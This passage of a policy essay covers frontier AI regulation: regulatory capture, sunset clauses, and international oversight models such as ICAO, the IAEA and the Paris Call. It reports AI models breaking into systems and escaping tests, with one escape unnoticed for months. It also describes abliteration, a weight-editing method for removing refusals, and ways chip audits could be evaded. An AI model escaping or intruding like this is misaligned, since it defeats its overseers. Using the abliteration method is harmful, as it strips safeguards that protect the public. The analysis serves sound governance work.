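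In *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2014), Daniel Carpenter and David Moss argued that scholars often infer capture merely because a company liked the result. They said that proving capture requires a defensible account of the public interest, evidence that policy moved away from it towards the industry's interest, and evidence that the industry intended and caused the shift. They also distinguished two degrees of capture. Under *strong capture*, the public would be better off with no regulation. Under *weak capture*, industry influence makes regulation worse but still better than nothing, which is a reason to repair the agency rather than abolish it.

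California's SB 53 meets only part of that test. Late amendments favoured developers by reducing the bill's penalties and narrowing its incident reports. But Governor Newsom had vetoed a stricter bill the year before, so a narrower bill may have served the public better than another veto. A researcher trying to establish capture would also need to know who asked for each amendment and why legislators agreed.

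Legitimate expertise is easiest to recognise when outsiders can check it. A developer may be the only party that knows why a monitor missed an attack, so a regulator should ask for an explanation and then check it against the developer's records. But technical knowledge does not give the developer the same authority over how many missed attacks the public should tolerate.

The two communities also overlap. Ziosi and colleagues disclose in *Trust but Verify* that one member of the report's writing group has since moved to Anthropic and another to California's emergency office, which receives the state's incident reports. One of its advisers now works at OpenAI. These moves suggest that a rule barring everyone with past or future industry ties would exclude many of the people who understand the subject, though they don't show that anyone's advice was biased.

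### What limits industry influence

The evidence for cooling-off periods, such as the year that senior bank examiners must wait before joining a bank they examined, is mixed. Haris Tabakovic and Thomas Wollmann (2018) found that US patent examiners granted more patents to firms that later hired them. Ed deHaan and colleagues (2015) found that government lawyers who pursued accounting fraud and later joined private law firms had generally enforced the law more aggressively than their colleagues, perhaps to show off their skill. Banning officials from joining a company they recently examined would address the problem found among patent examiners while leaving other private jobs open. The ban would still deter some specialists from working for the government, so the regulator might have to pay them during the waiting period.

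Open records help outsiders detect industry influence, though they don't necessarily stop it. Jason Webb Yackee and Susan Webb Yackee (2006) compared almost 1,700 public comments on more than 30 US federal rules with the changes agencies then made. The agencies tended to move towards what businesses wanted, and showed no similar response to other groups. The study was possible only because the comments were public. An AI regulator could publish its meetings with developers, the amendments they requested and its reasons for accepting them, while keeping details of a model's weaknesses confidential.

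The strongest evidence for having several overseers comes from banking. Federal and state examiners take turns inspecting many American banks on a fixed schedule. Sumit Agarwal and colleagues (2014) found that federal examiners downgraded the same banks about twice as often as state examiners did. A second overseer can therefore reveal that the first has been lenient, though some work is duplicated. The benefit depends on the bank being unable to choose who examines it. In 2007 the mortgage lender Countrywide moved to a federal regulator with a reputation for leniency, and it came close to collapse within a year.

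The FRONTIER Act contains a modest version of this safeguard. The Government Accountability Office would report to Congress every year on whether verification organisations were independent of the AI industry. State attorneys general who opted in would receive reports and could enforce parts of the act themselves, even if the federal government decided not to sue.

Governments can also pay someone to represent the public interest. Many American states fund a consumer advocate who argues against electricity companies when regulators set prices. Adam Fremeth, Guy Holburn and Pablo Spiller (2014) found that regulators allowed the companies lower returns in states with such advocates. An advocate in AI policy would have a harder job, because people agree that they want cheaper electricity but disagree about how much risk to accept for better AI. The advocate could do little without money for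 technical staff and access to the evidence that developers submit.

### The case against lasting rules

A rule can last a long time without being good. The Civil Aeronautics Board lasted more than 40 years and admitted no new major airline in its first four decades. The lack of competition benefited established airlines at passengers' expense. Lorries and railways were under similar controls for decades, and Congress began to ease them only in 1976, according to the Cato Institute. Patashnik's best example of a durable reform is airline deregulation, which removed rules that had themselves lasted for decades.

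AI rules could go out of date quickly, and specialists who must keep running an obsolete test have less time for better ones. If developers someday learn to verify a model's behaviour mathematically, keeping a large staff to interview safety managers might no longer be worth the money.

Fixed costs can hurt small companies most. Rebecca Janßen and colleagues (2022) estimated that the EU's data protection law caused about a third of the apps in Google's app store to leave and halved the number of new apps entering it. The estimate covers consumer apps, many of which earned very little, and does not account for the gains in privacy. Frontier laws mostly avoid this harm through their size thresholds. If lawmakers extended the audit duty to a company with $5 million in revenue, a $500,000 audit would take a tenth of that revenue.

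Lawmakers can respond with a *review clause*, which requires someone to examine a rule by a certain date, or with a *sunset clause*, under which the rule ends on that date unless the legislature renews it. If nobody acts, a rule with a review clause stays in force even if it is useless, whereas a sunset clause can end a rule that is still useful.

The United States lost its chemical security programme because Congress did not renew it in time. Federal inspectors had checked about 3,200 high-risk chemical sites for protection against terrorists. In July 2023 the House voted 409 to 1 to extend the programme, but one senator blocked a quick vote in the Senate and the inspectors' authority lapsed. A law that needed renewal every three years would have only about a 35% chance of lasting 30 years, even if Congress renewed it nine times out of ten (0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35).

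Sunset clauses therefore suit powers that would be dangerous if officials kept them by default, such as the FRONTIER Act's emergency orders, and technical limits that an agency can replace quickly. A duty to report incidents or admit inspectors is safer with a review clause, because the need for information will probably outlast any particular test. The same reasoning applies to overriding state law. The June draft's ban on state rules would have expired after three years, while the summary of the narrower July bill gives no end date.

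### Acting before the evidence is complete

*Trust but Verify* uses the term *evidence dilemma* for the danger of regulating AI either before the evidence is in or too late to prevent harm. The Carnegie report presents SB 53 as a partial solution, because the law makes developers produce evidence that can guide later rules. A duty to disclose is useful whether the risk turns out to be large or small, and mistakes in it are relatively easy to correct.

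That argument depends on the law collecting the right evidence. SB 53 probably did not require reports of the break-ins by OpenAI's and Anthropic's models, which were among the most informative events since the law took effect. The public learned of them because the companies chose to publish. The argument also assumes that warning signs will appear before any irreversible harm, and that lawmakers will act on them.

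In his report for the American Enterprise Institute, John Bailey proposes starting with mandatory transparency, which he says can hold developers to their own safety commitments. Americans for Responsible Innovation and its allies accept in their September letter that transparency is progress, but argue that it will fall short without binding federal standards. *Why AI safety requires more than industry self-regulation* (Wheeler, 2026) also opposes leaving the important decisions to developers.

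The two sides disagree mainly about whether disclosure will lead to action. If a poor safety framework drives away a developer's customers or prompts a new law within months, transparency may be enough for a while. Disclosure changes little if nobody outside the company can tell a good framework from a poor one. A legislature could settle part of this in advance by specifying what would trigger stronger duties, such as two unauthorised intrusions by AI models within a year. Lawmakers would then have to agree on the trigger before they knew which company it would affect.

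In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan (2026) put more weight on the rest of society. They regard AI as transformative and expect it to keep improving quickly, but think the speed of its effects will depend on how quickly people and organisations change. They call for institutional reform and describe societal resilience as the most neglected defence against AI risks.

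Resilience means limiting the damage, whichever model causes it. Hospitals can keep offline backups, software companies can repair flaws faster, and laboratories that sell synthetic DNA can screen their orders. These measures work against models whose developers ignore the law, and also help with accidents and ordinary crime. They also have a political advantage, because a hospital that has used its backups to recover from an attack will want to keep them, whoever wins the next election.

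But the people who run these defences need to know what to prepare for. A water company can't judge how quickly it must repair its control systems unless someone tells it what the newest models can break into, and developers usually find that out first. Resilience helps least where damage spreads faster than people can respond. Stocks of masks and vaccines would reduce deaths from an engineered pathogen, but many people could die before the vaccine reached them.

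## Oversight across national borders

A Norwegian water company may need to know which systems the newest American model can break into, but Norway's government can't tell it unless the developer or American officials share what they know. People in nearly every country use frontier models, and a few companies train them, mostly in the United States and China. Many governments conclude that national oversight cannot work alone. A developer might move to avoid one country's rules, and a government with strict rules might lose business to a laxer one. Developers might also face the same audit in several countries. Andrew Bailey, governor of the Bank of England, told the G20 group of large economies in August 2026 that frontier AI risks "will not respect national borders" (Fitzgerald, 2026, *New AI models pose risk to global financial system*).

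### How far one country's rules reach

The best-supported part of this argument is that few places make frontier models. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) argues that regulators could concentrate on five to ten companies, because frontier training needs huge data centres and scarce chips. Many steps in the AI supply chain have only one to three companies, while each dual-use good subject to nuclear export controls has between 6 and 59 manufacturers.

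In *G7 Leaders–CEOs Cooperative AI Governance*, Kirton (2026) wants the G7 countries to coordinate so that technology companies don't have to meet eight sets of national rules. Duplicate rules would strain the supply of outside evaluators more than developers' budgets. If each set required a $1 million audit, a large developer could easily pay the $8 million. But outside evaluators are scarce, and those repeating one another's tests would have less time to look for new faults.

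Companies seek out lenient governments when moving is cheap. Liberia, Panama and the Marshall Islands register more than 40% of the world's merchant shipping by tonnage, although few of the owners are based there. Other countries respond by inspecting foreign ships in their ports and detaining unsafe ones.

The EU AI Act similarly relies on market access, since it covers any developer that puts a model on sale in the EU. The threat of losing market access can also get inspectors into another country. For more than a decade, China refused to let the US accounting board inspect Chinese audit firms. In 2020 Congress threatened to remove the firms' clients from American stock exchanges, and in 2022 the board's inspectors began work in Hong Kong.

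A developer can also give up part of a market. In 2024 Meta said it would withhold from the EU its models that handle images, because regulation there was unpredictable. A developer can also gain a great deal from a model it uses only internally, whereas a cargo ship has to enter a port to earn money.

The country that makes the models has leverage too. According to Kirton, President Trump signed an order in June 2026 barring people connected to other G7 members from the best American models. A government whose hospitals depend on a foreign model will hesitate to provoke the country that can cut off access.

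### Four ways to cooperate

Governments can pool their test methods and results. In 2024, American, British and Singaporean institutes ran the same tests on one of Meta's models and found that small differences in method could change the scores. Such work informs each country's regulator but does not oblige anyone to act.

Under *mutual recognition*, one country accepts another's audit instead of repeating it. The United States and the EU have done this for medicine factory inspections since 2019, after the FDA assessed every member state's inspectorate. A similar agreement for AI would save evaluators time. But a developer could choose the most lenient country's auditors, as drivers chose lenient garages for their emissions tests, and every other country would have to accept the result.

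An international body that checks national regulators would reduce that danger. Each country's regulator would examine developers, and the international body would check whether the regulator had the laws, staff and access to do so properly.

Treaty inspection goes further by having international inspectors examine the activity itself, which for AI would mean visiting the data centres where developers train models. These inspections could reveal the most, but governments would have to admit foreigners to some of their most sensitive sites.

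### How ICAO checks aviation regulators

Under a 1944 treaty, countries recognize each other's certificates for aircraft and pilots if the issuing country meets the minimum standards of the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency with 193 member states. Since 1999, ICAO has carried out compulsory audits of national regulators to check whether countries meet those standards.

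A country first answers several hundred standard questions about its aviation laws, inspectors, licensing and accident investigations. ICAO's auditors then visit the regulator and check the answers against its files. They may also visit an airline or airport to see whether the regulator's inspections work as described. ICAO scores the country and publishes the result, and the country must submit a plan to correct the faults. Between visits, ICAO uses updates from the country and other information to decide where to send auditors next.

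The most serious finding is a *significant safety concern*, meaning a country is letting an airline or other operator work below the minimum standards, which creates an immediate risk. ICAO tells its other members and, if the country does not fix the problem quickly, the public. ICAO cannot ground an airline or fine a government, so any penalty has to come from other countries.

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) audited Thailand in January 2015 and published a concern about its airline certificates that June. Japan and South Korea had already blocked new flights by Thai airlines, and in December the United States barred them from starting new routes there. Thailand set up a new regulator and re-examined its airlines, and ICAO lifted the concern in October 2017.

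International aviation oversight works because airlines need other countries' permission to land. But it is limited by the quality of each country's regulator, and even a regulator with good laws and many inspectors can approve a dangerous aircraft, as the FAA did with the 737 MAX.

### How the IAEA inspects nuclear material

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects the material itself. Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, countries without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and accept *safeguards*, which are checks that nobody has diverted nuclear material to a weapon:

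1. The country declares its nuclear material and facilities, and keeps accounts of what enters and leaves each one.
2. IAEA inspectors visit to count, weigh and sample the material, and compare the results with the accounts.
3. Seals and cameras show whether anyone has moved material between visits.
4. Inspectors look for undeclared work, for example by wiping surfaces to collect traces of uranium or plutonium. More than 140 countries have accepted an extra agreement that gives inspectors wider access. The IAEA introduced it after Iraq's secret weapons programme came to light in 1991.
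5. If inspectors find a breach, the agency's 35-country board can demand a remedy and report the country to the UN Security Council, which can impose sanctions.

The timing of the checks depends on how quickly someone could turn the material into a bomb. The IAEA treats eight kilograms of plutonium as roughly enough for one weapon and aims to detect the loss of that much separated plutonium within a month.

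In 1992, samples taken by International Atomic Energy Agency inspectors showed that North Korea had separated plutonium more often than it had declared. The agency's board reported the case to the Security Council the next year. North Korea expelled the inspectors in 2002, announced its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty in January 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. The safeguards detected the breach but could not stop a government willing to accept the consequences.

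Belfield proposes an International AI Agency on this pattern. Countries would need an approved system for regulating frontier AI before they could import the most advanced chips. Inspection would have to concentrate on computing hardware, because inspectors can count chips as they count fuel rods, whereas anyone with access to a trained model can copy it onto a drive.

In one method Belfield describes, an auditor sends calculations to randomly chosen chips. A chip that does not answer in time may be busy with an undeclared training run, and the auditor learns nothing about its other work. If a secret run occupies a tenth of a data centre's chips, the chance that 30 random challenges all miss it is 0.9³⁰, or about 4%. This assumes the auditor has a complete list of the chips, but a company could leave a whole building off the list, as Iraq did with its secret nuclear sites.

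The nuclear treaty also exempts the five countries that had tested weapons before 1967, which accept inspections only voluntarily. An AI treaty with a similar exemption for the United States and China would leave most frontier developers uninspected.

### What exists for AI in late 2026

No international body can inspect a frontier developer or order it to do anything. The four main initiatives rely on voluntary cooperation, and one of them is still an idea.

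| Initiative | Members | Powers | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network of national AI institutes | Ten founders: Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the UK and the US | None over developers; members test models under their own laws or agreements | Founded in November 2024 |
| Technology Stability Board | None yet | None yet; Canada wants it to evaluate models before release | Proposal |
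| Paris Call for AI Safety and Security | Nine governments and about ten companies, without the US or China | None; signatories make promises | Signed on 9 November 2026; open to others |
| US and China dialogue | The two governments | None; they exchange views and can report incidents to each other | Agreed in September 2026 |

The network does shared scientific work, as reflected in its current name, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Agreement on how to test a model would make mutual recognition of audits easier later, because a country has little reason to accept a foreign audit that it can't compare with its own.

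Canada's proposal for a "technology stability board" followed the G7 summit at Évian in June. OpenAI's Sam Altman suggested a forum where countries could set common standards, and Prime Minister Mark Carney compared it to the Financial Stability Board, according to an OpenAI executive quoted by Hemmadi (2026). In September, Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, said he had discussed the board with his G7 counterparts, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Minister says he's working with G7 to set up AI safety organization* (2026). On 3 December he was still calling for it to be set up very quickly, according to Karadeglija's *AI minister says need for global tech stability board is urgent* (2026).

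The G20 created the Financial Stability Board in 2009, after the financial crisis. The board coordinates national regulators and reviews whether members follow agreed standards, but its decisions are not legally binding. A similar body for AI could do some of what ICAO does. It could not do the pre-release testing that Solomon wants unless governments gave it access to the models, and it could not keep a dangerous model off the market.

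Other proposals at Évian were for groups with a narrower membership. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic and Google DeepMind called for a US-led AI coalition*, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind called for a coalition led by the US. PYMNTS reports that it would have excluded China. The summit produced no binding commitments. Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer, but make it enforceable* (2026) advises governments to accept the companies' proposal for joint standards only if the standards are enforceable and governments and civil society help write them.

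### The Paris Call

French President Emmanuel Macron hosted the meeting that produced the Paris Call. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) gives the first list of signatory governments: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) adds Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom. Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI are among the companies that signed, but Google and Meta did not.

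The governments and companies promise to work towards a common way to evaluate frontier models, to publish non-sensitive findings, and to share warnings about serious incidents. Developers commit to being able to shut down models under their control, including during training and internal use. This commitment covers internal models that rules based on sales do not cover, such as the one behind the Hugging Face attack.

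The promise to support independent evaluation is weaker. Developers will do so "as appropriate and consistent with existing practices and arrangements", so a company could arguably comply by changing nothing. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) points out that the declaration sets no shared limits on risk, and the French safety group CeSIA complained that it was too weak. *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* (Nichols, 2026) says that nobody has explained how the commitments will be enforced.

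Voluntary promises between governments have some value. Kirton reports that G7 members have complied with 74% of their summit commitments on AI and quantum computing, and the United States with 76%. Those figures don't show how often a government did something it would not otherwise have done. The Paris Call also depends partly on companies that have commercial reasons to delay. Britain may try to build on the Call. Libnanews' *Sécurité internationale de l'IA* (2026) reports that Britain wants to take international AI standards to the G20 in 2027.

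### The United States and China

During Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington in September 2026, the United States and China agreed to hold a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and to open a channel for reporting incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments confirming this in nearly identical words, although the White House called the subject "super intelligence". Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) gives November as the date for the next round.

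An incident channel could be valuable even without inspectors. If an American model escaped a test and attacked a Chinese power company, American officials could explain that it was an accident before China treated it as an attack by the US government. The channel would work only if the developer had noticed the escape and told its own government. In one case, Anthropic took months to notice an escape.

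Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). But neither side has explained how that would work, according to Udinmwen (*Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026). Carney also met Xi that month and called the lack of global AI governance an "enormous risk", but Canada's account of their talks included no mechanism or timetable (EconoTimes, *Carney Calls for Global AI Governance After Xi Jinping Talks*, 2026).

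### The American objection

On 22 September, Canada and 19 other countries asked UN members to explore an international institution that could set AI standards and help verify compliance. The same day, Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States rejected any attempt to "construct a globalist scheme" to control AI, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Canada joins calls for stronger oversight of AI* (2026). Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, had already told the Security Council in September 2025 that the United States rejected centralised international control of AI, and he defended national sovereignty.

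The arguments for this position are serious. American companies make many of the leading models, so international inspectors would often see American secrets, and some inspectors would come from rival countries. American voters can remove a president who regulates badly, but not the board of an international agency. And if China evaded a treaty that the United States obeyed, the treaty would slow only the United States.

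Nuclear inspectors have handled commercial and military secrets for decades, which partly answers the worry about leaks. Cheating is a harder problem, because no country has tested a way to verify an AI treaty against a government determined to break it. Xi urged safeguards at the White House while Trump resisted curbs, according to The Business Times' *'Under human control'* (2026), but a government can endorse safeguards in a speech much more easily than it can give inspectors access to a data centre.

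These objections apply mainly to treaty inspection. Under mutual recognition, American auditors could examine American developers, and other governments could accept the auditors' reports. Trump agreed to the channel with China within days of his UN speech, so his administration evidently accepts some cooperation when it negotiates the terms itself.

### A developer that moves training abroad

Suppose a Californian developer trains its next model in a country with no AI law. It would gain little if it still sold the model in the EU or New York, because the laws there cover models on their markets wherever they were trained. Training abroad would matter more if the developer used the model only for its own research. California could still demand records from the company's offices and penalise it at home, but its inspectors could not enter a foreign data centre without the host government's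 consent.

Sharing test methods would not help with this. Mutual recognition would help only if the host country had a regulator whose audits other countries could trust. A body like ICAO could report that the host lacked such a regulator, and other countries could then refuse models trained there or stop selling the host advanced chips. Treaty inspectors could enter the data centre, but only if the host had joined the treaty.

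A country that wanted to attract data centres might stay out, so Belfield's proposal makes access to chips the reward for joining. That leverage weakens as training becomes more efficient. Belfield expects a frontier training run in 2030 could need five gigawatts of electricity, as much as a city of a million people uses, which would be impossible to hide. If the computing needed for the same ability then fell 23-fold in three years, as it would at Epoch AI's estimated rate, a similar run would need only about 220 megawatts. Belfield accepts that the proposal would be much less compelling if better algorithms or training spread over many sites reduced the need for huge data centres.

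### A model that anyone can download

When a developer publishes a model's weights, people can run the model on their own computers and change it. One way to remove its safeguards is *abliteration*. Someone compares the model's internal activity on harmful and harmless requests, finds the pattern that separates the two, and edits the weights so that the model can no longer produce that pattern. In many models, this stops most refusals. Abliteration takes far less computing than training a model, and the altered copy can spread as easily as the original.

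None of the four kinds of cooperation reaches an altered copy of a model on a private computer. Governments can use shared tests to learn what the copy can do, but not to remove it. A recognised audit covers the version that the auditor examined, and even a national regulator with a perfect score from an international body can't recall a file from thousands of unknown users. Treaty inspectors could look for large data centres that run such a model, but not for every small server. Hugging Face, which hosts many downloadable models, signed the Paris Call and could remove dangerous copies from its own site, but people could still share them elsewhere.

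The Paris Call asks developers only to acknowledge this risk and the importance of addressing it, while preserving the benefits of open models. Because these models can be downloaded, independent researchers can study them without asking the developer, and hospitals can use them without sending patients' records to another company.

Countries can achieve more by cooperating before a model's weights are public than after. Testers could remove the model's safeguards and measure what it can do without them, since someone else will probably remove them after release. Other countries could accept those results, and an international body could check that each national regulator required the test. Chinese developers publish some of the strongest downloadable models, so an arrangement without China would miss many of the models that most need testing. China takes part in a dialogue with Washington,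 but that dialogue has no power to require a test.
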